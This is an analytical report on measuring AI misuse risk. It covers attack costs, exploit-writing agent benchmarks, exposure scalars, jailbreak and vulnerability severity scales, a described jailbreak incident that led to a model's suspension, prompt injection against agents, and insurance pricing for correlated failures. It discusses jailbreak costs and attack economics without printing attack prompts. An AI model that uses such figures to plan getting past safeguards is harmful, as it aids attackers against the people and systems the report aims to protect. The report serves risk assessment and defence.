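The objection is strongest when a regulator is deciding whether a developer may release a model, because most customers have not yet connected it to anything. It's stronger still for models that anyone can download, since the developer can neither see nor change how people deploy them. A regulator could base the release decision on the tools and default permissions that the developer offers, and require further evidence from deployers that grant wider permissions.

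## Price and access: who can afford to use a model, and how often

Price affects risk in three ways. When queries get cheaper, people send more of them, which creates more chances for failure. Lower prices also let attackers make more attempts on the same budget. A company may also give people who pay little or nothing a weaker model or weaker safeguards.

In November, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Fable by 20%. Version 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for version 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A customer with a fixed budget can now buy 25% more tokens and, if the failure rate stays the same, can expect 25% more failures. Actual use could grow by less, because many customers already make all the queries they need, or by more, because a lower price attracts new customers.

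For an attacker whose attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is

**cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success**

If each attempt to attack a model costs $1 and one in 1,000 works, a successful attack costs $1,000 on average. A 20% price cut lowers that to $800, and the developer would have to make attacks succeed 20% less often to bring it back to $1,000. Safety tests run before and after the price cut would give the same failure rate.

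### What a successful attack costs

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) gives costs for ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 cases in which an AI agent tries to write a program that takes advantage of a software flaw (an exploit). The DoGNAVY agents ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They succeeded in 157 cases, at an average cost of $20.91 per attempted case, or about $116 per success. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI doesn't offer for download, succeeded in 129 cases, at $35.43 per attempted case, or about $239 per success. Part of the gap may come from DoGNAVY's agent software rather than the models.

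Easier targets cost far less. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that looks for common flaws in JavaScript packages. Each valid exploit cost between 5 and 8 cents, depending on how one counts packages with several exploits.

These figures understate the cost of a real attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, counts the model's tokens and paid database lookups but leaves out servers, storage and analysts' time. A criminal would also have to choose a victim, avoid detection and make money from the break-in. But the study also stops any run that reaches a spending limit and counts it as a failure, whereas a determined attacker could keep paying.

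Cheap exploits also change which targets are worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that writing an exploit costs about the same however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Suppose an exploit takes $50,000 of expert work and earns $10 per victim. The attacker profits only with more than 5,000 victims. If the exploit cost $116, 12 victims would be enough, and obscure, badly maintained software would become worth attacking.

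An attacker using a closed model may first need a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as explosives or hacking. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker pays this once and can reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so over 1,000 requests the $58 would add less than 6 cents to each.

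### Why the price of tokens can mislead

A model with a higher price per token can be cheaper to use if it needs fewer tokens. For example, a task costs $8 on a model that uses 200,000 tokens at $40 per million, but $10 on a model that uses a million tokens at $10 per million.

A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per run, as *MobileCybench* (2026) shows in its tests of how well agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. On the app audiobookshelf, a run cost $14.27 on average with Claude Opus 5 and $21.17 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which is normally much cheaper per token. On another app, moodle, a run cost $17.75 with Opus 5 and $8.27 with GLM-5.2. A run can be cheap because the agent gave up early, so an assessor should compare costs per success where they are available.

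Spending more doesn't reliably produce better results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of one agent, costing $18.21 and $59 an hour, found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. The token price therefore gives an assessor a poor estimate of what an attacker can afford.

### Free users and vetted users

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. If a company gives free users a smaller model, a safety score for its best model could apply to less than a tenth of its users. An assessor needs the failure rate and query volume for each pricing tier.

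Even paying customers don't always get an answer from the model they chose, because Fable 5 passes some risky queries to the older Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 launched in June, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Models that cost the same can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and they cost the same. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A capability test would rate both the same, although very different groups of people can use the capabilities it measures.

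### Actors, attempts, success and harm

To estimate how much harm attackers could do with an AI model, researchers need to consider more than its price. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the risk into four factors:

**risk = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success**

This is the formula for expected harm with the number of opportunities divided into attackers and attempts. The method has six steps:

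1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and the attack itself into the steps that must succeed.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
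6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that gives a range for the total harm.

The marginal risk is the difference between the totals with and without AI. AI can raise all four factors by drawing in people who lacked the skill, speeding up each attack, helping with steps that used to fail, and letting attackers demand larger ransoms. Because the factors multiply, a 25% rise in each would make the risk 2.4 times as high.

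*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For one kind of attack on small and medium-sized businesses, the paper estimates that without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. About 10% of these attempts would succeed, resulting in about 200 successful attacks a year.

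In this scenario, money hardly limits the number of attempts. Each group has about ten people and up to $1 million, and its software and servers cost only a few thousand dollars a month. Staff time is the tighter limit, and an estimate based on it alone would be 150 attempts a year. Cheaper tokens would therefore increase the number of attacks mainly where agents can replace staff. Price would matter much more to an amateur with $1,000, the budget in another scenario. At DoGNAVY's $116 per success, that would pay for about eight exploits.

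The modelled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor was the main cause across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor. That finding may not last, because with fully autonomous agents the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people are attacking (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

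The evidence behind these results is thin. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts, estimated it in the other eight. Where both gave estimates, the humans predicted a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. The fall in risk in the remaining two scenarios may partly reflect how Claude handled uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

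### The exposure scalar

The nine scenarios assume that attackers can use all of the AI's dangerous capabilities. In practice, access depends on the release condition, which is the way a developer makes a model available. Anterola and colleagues adjust for this with an exposure scalar:

**harm under a release condition = exposure scalar × harm with public API access**

An API lets customers' software send queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Public API access has a scalar of 1. Restricted access has a scalar below 1, and open weights can have one above 1 because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

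The scalar can differ between types of attacker. To calculate it, Anterola and colleagues multiply the share of attackers who get access by how much of the model's capability they can use, how much work they can do with it, and how often they escape detection, then add an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the model. Price isn't a separate factor, but a high price or a usage limit would reduce the amount of work an attacker could do.

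Their worked example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. One pathway is ransomware against large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a further 10% with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is

**50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year**

The table gives the scalars for three of their five attacker tiers. The last column applies the middle tier's scalar to the $12 billion.

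| Release condition | Low-skill attackers | Middle tier | Nation-state attackers | Added ransomware harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | 1 | $12 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $108 million |
| Developer's own use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

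Anterola and colleagues call all their parameters "author-calibrated priors", chosen to illustrate the method, and they cite no source for the scalars. The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives to the existing 50,000 attempts. If the success rate of those attempts rose from the assumed 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

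The scalars for safety filters are the least convincing. They imply that filters work better against nation-states than against amateurs, although skilled attackers are usually better at jailbreaks. A single set of values also can't describe every developer's filters, because the cost of a jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models. Anterola and colleagues want audits to replace these guesses with measurements, such as how often people get through identity checks. They draw a firm conclusion only about public API access, which in their model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year even with the lowest estimate of current cybercrime.

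The scalar doesn't depend on how many people use a model. A public API has a scalar of 1 whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can sign up for a small service as easily as a large one, but it would be wrong for accidents.

### When attackers can use another model

Restricting a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't do with the alternatives. On ExploitGym, open-weight agents wrote more exploits than GPT-5.5 at about half the cost per success. An attacker who wanted such exploits would lose little if OpenAI blocked access to GPT-5.5.

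Estimates by Anterola and colleagues give a rough idea of how large this effect is. Across all ten of their pathways, public API access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year, compared with $55.9 billion for one at the level of GPT-5.5. If the weaker model were already public, releasing the stronger one would add only $12 billion a year.

Restricting a model can increase accidental harm. Suppose a regulator withdrew the hypothetical Model A, which fails on 1 prompt in 100,000, and all its users moved to Model B, which fails on 1 in 500. Their billion prompts a day would produce 2 million failures instead of 10,000.

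But every developer can make the same argument. If two companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, yet withdrawing both would prevent all the harm that depends on them. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which each company feels pressure to match its competitors' weakest safeguards.

The reply is right about rules that apply to every developer, and a regulator who can set such rules should count the harm from all the models together. But it doesn't show that one company acting alone would prevent much harm. To decide how much of the total harm each company should answer for, an assessor could use the Shapley value, which Murray and colleagues use to divide an increase in risk among its causes. Each model's share is the harm it adds, averaged over every order in which the models could have appeared. With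 only the two models above, the weaker one adds $55.9 billion if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is about $28 billion. The stronger one's share is about $40 billion, and the two shares add up to $67.9 billion.

The argument from availability is weakest for a model that is well ahead of the rest. In the tests that Anterola and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 trials, and none of the models released before April 2026 completed it. Restricting a model like Mythos Preview can delay attackers until other models catch up, which gives defenders time to fix their software.

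Releasing a model's weights openly can end that delay permanently. A company can tighten the safeguards on an API or withdraw access, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The first open release of a capable model makes later restrictions less effective, so an assessor should count that lasting effect as part of the harm from the release.

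## How software vulnerability scoring handles exposure, and its use for AI

Security teams have long had to rank the flaws in ordinary software, because researchers report tens of thousands a year and no organisation can fix them all at once. An early severity score let teams weight a flaw by how many of their systems it affected, but the weighting often gave bad results and later versions dropped it. Teams now mostly rate severity separately and consider exposure when they decide what to fix first.

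### What CVSS, EPSS and SSVC measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do to the affected system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the industry body that maintains CVSS, describes two optional adjustments. Threat metrics lower the score if, for example, nobody has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so. Environmental metrics adapt the score to a particular organisation. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

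The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, and can help organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that CVSS-based patching takes. But the estimate is for attacks anywhere in the world, so it doesn't show whether a particular organisation runs the affected software or what it would lose in an attack.

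Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Users answer a few questions about a flaw, and a decision tree maps their answers to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or deferring the fix. Companies that write software and organisations that run it use different trees because they make different decisions.

The three systems produce different kinds of output for the same flaw. CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the Apache Struts framework for building websites, lets an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. In 2017, attackers used it to steal data on about 147 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. The table's CVSS score and SSVC answers are based on ratings in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* by Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024). The EPSS entry is a guess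 based on the flaw's history.

| System | Result for the Struts flaw |
|---|---|
| CVSS 3 base score | 9.8 out of 10 |
| EPSS | Probably close to 100%, since attackers have used it widely |
| SSVC | Active exploitation, highest usefulness to attackers, total technical impact, minimal impact on public safety |

None of these results depends on how many servers ran Struts or how many people's data they held. An empty test server would get the same CVSS base score as the server at Equifax. The SSVC answers also involve judgement. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three language models rate the flaw, their CVSS ratings all matched the official ones, but they rated the impact on public safety as significant.

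### Why CVSS no longer has a "target distribution" metric

NIAC (2004), the report to the US government that launched CVSS, included an environmental metric called target distribution, which version 2 kept. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, defines it as the proportion of an organisation's systems that a flaw could affect. The last step in calculating the environmental score was to multiply by a weight based on this proportion.

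| Target distribution | Share of systems at risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0% | 0 |
| Low | 1–25% | 0.25 |
| Medium | 26–75% | 0.75 |
| High | 76–100% | 1 |

In their example of a flaw in the Apache web server, the environmental score could range from 0 to 9.2, depending on this weight and how much collateral damage the organisation expected.

The weight could make a dangerous flaw look trivial. The Struts flaw would have had a base score of 10 under version 2. If the vulnerable servers had made up less than a quarter of a company's network, the environmental score could not have exceeded 2.5, even with the highest rating for potential damage. Yet Equifax's attackers got in through a single online portal. In *cvss questions*, a post to a security mailing list, fire0088 (2011) complained of the same problem. The poster's client had such a large and varied network that nearly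 every flaw fell into the lowest band, which reduced scores of 8 to 10 to about 1.5 to 2.5.

A share also doesn't indicate the number of systems. One percent of the network could be one machine at a small firm and 1,000 at a large one, but both firms would use a weight of 0.25. Since the weight could not exceed 1, wide use could not raise a score above the flaw's severity.

Version 3, released in 2015, dropped target distribution, most likely because that metric mixed up how bad a flaw is for an affected system with how many systems have it. Version 3 lets users change the base metrics to suit their own systems, for example by giving a lower rating to a server that outsiders can't reach. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that under version 3.1 exposure is an external factor, which users have to add when they analyse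 risk.

Weighting by the share of vulnerable systems makes sense when each affected machine adds to the harm, as when a flaw makes computers crash, but not for break-ins, where one vulnerable machine may be enough to get into the whole network. Accidents and deliberate misuse of AI models differ in the same way.

### The US directive that replaced severity deadlines

On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed how federal agencies decide which flaws to fix first. Under an earlier directive, agencies had to use CVSS to set priorities. CISA (2026) replaced it with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases deadlines on four factors:

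- whether the public can reach the affected system
- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must install a fix within three days and check whether an attacker has already broken in. Low-risk flaws can sometimes wait until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The change came partly because AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner after a fix comes out.

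The Struts flaw meets the most serious condition for all four factors on a public server, but would meet only three on an internal test server. The directive therefore distinguishes two cases with the same CVSS base score.

The directive treats exposure as a yes-or-no question about each system, so a public website with ten visitors counts the same as one with 10 million. Scale matters less directly, in that an agency with a thousand vulnerable public servers has a thousand urgent fixes to make, and a fully automated attack can hit all of them at once. For AI, this kind of exposure is closer to a model's integration surface than to its reach.

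Agencies have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines in every case, so there is little evidence yet of how well the approach works. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, doubts that CISA can make agencies carry out real risk assessments after deep cuts to its budget and staff.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The same week, the US government had to decide how serious a flaw in an AI model was, and there was no agreed way to rate it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt it past those safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

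On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the administration relied on a report from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

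Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so "hundreds of millions" probably refers to people who could have used it rather than actual users.

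Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic about this jailbreak. Anthropic gave a copy of the research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security specialist. After reading it, she argued that finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work. She and dozens of other practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export limits on AI models might sometimes be justified, but only under a transparent process with clear rules.

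The experts made a strong case about one technique, but they didn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were secure in general. According to Anthropic's own report on the model, which CNAS cites, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to new models and telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote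 that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers can't tell from that explanation how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors rate a jailbreak on four axes and add up the ratings to find its level.

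| Axis | What gives a higher rating | What the axis doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking attackers further beyond the tools they already have | How many attackers use the model |
| Breadth | Working on more kinds of target or attack | How many people or products the jailbreak affects |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needing less effort and less skill with language models | How many attempts attackers make |
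| Discoverability | Being easier for attackers to find or obtain | How many people have access to the model |

None of the axes measures how many people use the model, how many queries it handles or what systems are connected to it. Breadth covers the range of tasks a jailbreak unlocks rather than exposure. Discoverability comes closest to measuring exposure, because more attackers can use a public technique than a secret one. But a public technique that worked on two equally capable models would get the same rating for both, even if one was open to anyone and the other had only twenty vetted customers.

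If the rating for capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and assign CJS-0. Otherwise, they can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new vulnerability in widely used software. The second reason concerns wide use of the vulnerable software, not of the AI model.

IT Brief New Zealand describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, and help with an attack that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0. Anthropic's other examples use Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can already detect it.

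By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak also gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. If so, this jailbreak, which took Fable 5 offline, would apparently have rated CJS-0 on the scale the model's developer wrote afterwards. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to measure capability gain, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

Leaving out the number of users is reasonable for deliberate hacking, because having more ordinary users doesn't make a jailbreak more useful to criminals. It's harder to justify leaving out who can access the model, since that affects how many attackers could use the technique. The scale would be unsuitable for prompt injection, where the victims are the model's own users and the damage depends on what they have connected to the model.

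Two other proposals cover exposure more fully. CNAS recommends rating a jailbreak on four axes: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, which CNAS calls diffusion, is a rough measure of the number of potential attackers.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and up to 4 of the points depend on the share of tested developers and models that the jailbreak affects. A technique that works on every developer's models can therefore score much higher than one that works on a single developer's. But the formula doesn't include the number of users, so a developer with a billion users has the same weight as one with a thousand.

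### AIVSS: adding an agent's abilities to a CVSS score

OWASP designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, and version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS score. Assessors then rate ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how freely it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far instructions in ordinary language control it
- how much information about its surroundings it acts on
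- how unpredictable it is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it keeps memories
- whether it can switch between identities or roles
- how much it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent closes:

**AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor**

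The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a message to a customer-service agent, which passes it on to other agents and causes them to fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1. Six of the ten characteristics, including acting without approval and working with other agents, get a full 1 and the other four get 0.5, so the ratings add up to 8. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no safeguards, the calculation is

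**7.1 + (2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97) = 9.35, or 9.4 after rounding**

That moves the flaw from "high" to "critical". If the system had been much less autonomous and connected, with ratings that added up to 2, the score would have been 7.7. With the original ratings and strong safeguards, it would have been 6.3, which is lower than the initial CVSS score, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor".

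AIVSS includes much of the integration surface that CJS leaves out, and it can help identify a better fix. When a minor flaw gets a high score because of the agent's abilities, OWASP advises the organisation to restrict the agent first, for example by removing some tools or requiring approval for more actions.

But the ten ratings in AIVSS count equally, so full scores for long-term memory and for power over critical systems add the same amount. AIVSS scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Of the flaws in OWASP's first eight examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven are critical under AIVSS. OWASP tells users to treat all scores in the same band as equal, so for these flaws AIVSS would be less help than CVSS in deciding what to fix first. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate the main risks and assumed no safeguards, so scores in practice may be more spread out.

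The formula includes neither the number of users nor the number of queries, and multiplying the score by the number of users would not fix this. OWASP warns that the scores only rank flaws, so a flaw rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one rated 4. Multiplying by users would rate a minor flaw (score 3) with 3 million users as equal to a critical one (score 9) with 1 million, although the critical flaw might do a thousand times as much harm to each person.

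Using CVSS alone for AI would be worse, if Mansour Bahar and Wazan are right. They rated 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft, with CVSS, SSVC and two older systems. The ratings hardly varied between attacks, which suggests that the categories don't fit such attacks well. But the evidence is weak, because language models from 2024 did the rating, with human review, and averaging three models' ratings would itself have reduced the variation.

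### Whether the score should depend on the deployment

Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of the AIVSS project, criticizes Anthropic's proposal mainly for leaving out context. The same jailbreak might affect a customer-service chatbot or an agent that can change a company's live systems, and these are very different risks. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreak scores should account for the data the model can reach and what it can do on its own. It also expresses doubt that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models are being rated.

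Defenders of a common score can reply that it's only useful if it means the same thing everywhere. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* describes base metrics as constant over time and across users' environments. Mell and colleagues say that software companies and security analysts usually set the base score because they know the flaw best, and that each user adds the environmental metrics because it knows its own systems best. If a jailbreak had a different level for every customer, Anthropic and the government could not have used a single rating to discuss whether to withdraw Fable 5.

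This arrangement is weak because users can skip the second step. The US government used CVSS to set patching priorities for years, although it warns in its own database that CVSS doesn't measure risk. Resilient Cyber predicts that most organisations won't add context to jailbreak scores either. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the version 4 calculation assumes the worst case when threat and environmental information is missing. That gives organisations a reason to supply that information, but if few do, too many flaws will look urgent.

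CISA's directive deals with the problem by making context compulsory. A similar set of questions could work for AI, as in this illustration.

| Factor | Question for a jailbreak | Question for a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Can anyone sign up to use the model? | Does the agent read material from strangers? |
| Known exploitation | Have criminals used the technique? | Have attackers used it against real users? |
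| Automation | Does it work without a skilled person? | Can one message attack many agents? |
| Impact | Does it unlock one harmful task or many? | Can the agent spend money or send private data? |

These questions don't require accurate usage data, and they keep the developer's severity rating the same for everyone. But the answers would be the same for an email assistant with a thousand users as for one with a million, so an assessor who cares about the total harm from prompt injection would also need the number of connected mailboxes.

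Developers of hosted models can supply such numbers more easily than most software companies, because every query passes through their servers. They can also fix a problem for everyone at once. Anthropic's new classifier covered all of Fable 5's users when the model returned, whereas every company that ran Struts had to install the fix itself. How long people remain exposed can therefore matter as much as how many are exposed. A prompt injection that threatens a million mailboxes for two days creates 2 million user-days of exposure. One that threatens 100,000 users of a downloadable agent creates 6 million if they take an average of 60 days to update.

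CVSS version 4 has supplemental metrics, which record facts such as whether an attacker can automate the attack but don't change the score. A developer could publish these figures in the same way, listing users, connected accounts and the time needed for a fix. A company choosing an agent could then look at severity and its own permissions, while a regulator could use the same report to estimate the total harm.

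## Insurance: pricing by exposure and the problem of correlated failure

A vulnerability score only has to rank flaws, but an insurer has to set a price in dollars and loses money if that price is too low. Insurers therefore routinely multiply by exposure. They also worry about whether the failures will all happen at once, which expected harm doesn't capture.

### How insurers set a price

An exposure, in the insurance sense, is one unit of risk, such as one car insured for one year. Werner and Modlin, in a textbook on setting insurance prices, define two quantities that insurers calculate from past claims:

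**frequency = claims ÷ exposures**

**severity = losses ÷ claims**

Multiplying the frequency of claims by their severity, or average cost, gives the average loss per exposure, which insurers call the pure premium. In a textbook example, 2 million exposures lead to 100,000 claims that cost $300 million in total. The frequency is 5%, the severity is $3,000, and the pure premium is $150. Customers pay $200 on average, which leaves $50 for handling claims, other expenses and profit. The pure premium calculation is the formula for expected harm applied to one unit of exposure.

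Insurers then adjust the price. Steelworkers on tall buildings have more accidents than office clerks, so their employers pay more per dollar of payroll. Insurers may also need to correct old claims for inflation or a change in the law. For a large company, they may start from the company's own record of losses instead of the standard rates.

### Choosing an exposure base for AI

Werner and Modlin give three criteria for the unit, or exposure base. Expected loss should double when the number of units doubles. The count should be objective and inexpensive to check. An insurer should also be reluctant to replace the unit its industry already uses, because a change can cause large swings in customers' premiums and make old data hard to use.

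The first two criteria often conflict. For product liability, the best unit would be the number of products in use, but few manufacturers know it, so insurers use sales. Sales work better for cups of coffee than for lawnmowers, which people keep for years. An insurer that can't determine the exposure can't be sure of charging the right premium, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) points out.

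The candidates for AI involve the same trade-off.

| Unit | Does expected loss rise in proportion? | Can an insurer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Roughly, for accidental failures in similar kinds of use | Yes, if the developer shares its records |
| Users | Only if people use the model about equally | Fairly easily, though one person can have several accounts |
| Revenue | Only while prices and the share of free users stay the same | Yes, from audited accounts |
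| Agent actions | Roughly, for actions of the same kind | Only with complete logs |

Revenue is the easiest measure of exposure to use, and insurers already price general liability partly on sales. But after a price cut like Anthropic's in November, the same revenue corresponds to more use, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. Workers' compensation has a similar problem. Insurers base premiums on payroll, so a high-wage firm pays more than a low-wage firm for the same hours of work. In the 1980s there was pressure to switch to hours for medical cover, but insurers kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition.

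Queries are probably the best unit of exposure for a chatbot that gives advice. They work badly for agents, since a request for a rhyme and a request that starts an hour of unsupervised work each count as one. Actions are a better unit for agents, but simply counting them treats a file search and a payment as equal. A $200,000 house has a higher expected loss than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as high, so home insurers typically count houses and use the value to adjust the rate. An insurer could likewise count an agent's actions and adjust the rate for its permissions.

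Different parts of the cover can use different units of exposure. A general liability policy can already use payroll for one part and floor space for another.

### Why the same expected loss can be far riskier

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. The expected loss is

**1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year**

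This is the right figure whether the firms fail separately or together. But the spread around it, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation, depends heavily on the correlation ρ between any two firms' losses. For n firms that each have a probability p of loss, it is

**standard deviation = $1 million × √[np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]**

| Correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent losses) | $3.1 million |
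| 0.01 | $10.4 million |
| 0.1 | $31.6 million |
| 1 (one fault strikes every firm) | $99.5 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in claims data, more than triples the standard deviation, because 1,000 firms form almost half a million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance.

The expected annual loss per firm is $10,000 whether losses are independent or all come from one fault that would strike every firm at once. In the first case, an insurer with $30 million available would run out of money less than once in a million years. In the second, it has a 99% chance of no loss in a given year and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. If investors want a 5% annual return on the capital they put at risk, and there are no other costs, the insurer could charge each firm about $11,000 in the first case but would have to charge about $57,000 in the second to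 be sure of paying every claim.

Using more models makes disasters smaller but more frequent. If the 1,000 firms were split equally among ten models that failed independently, the chance of at least one fault in a year would rise from 1% to almost 10%. Each fault would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, and the standard deviation of annual losses would fall to about $31 million. A risk assessment that adds up expected harm would give the same result for one model as for ten.

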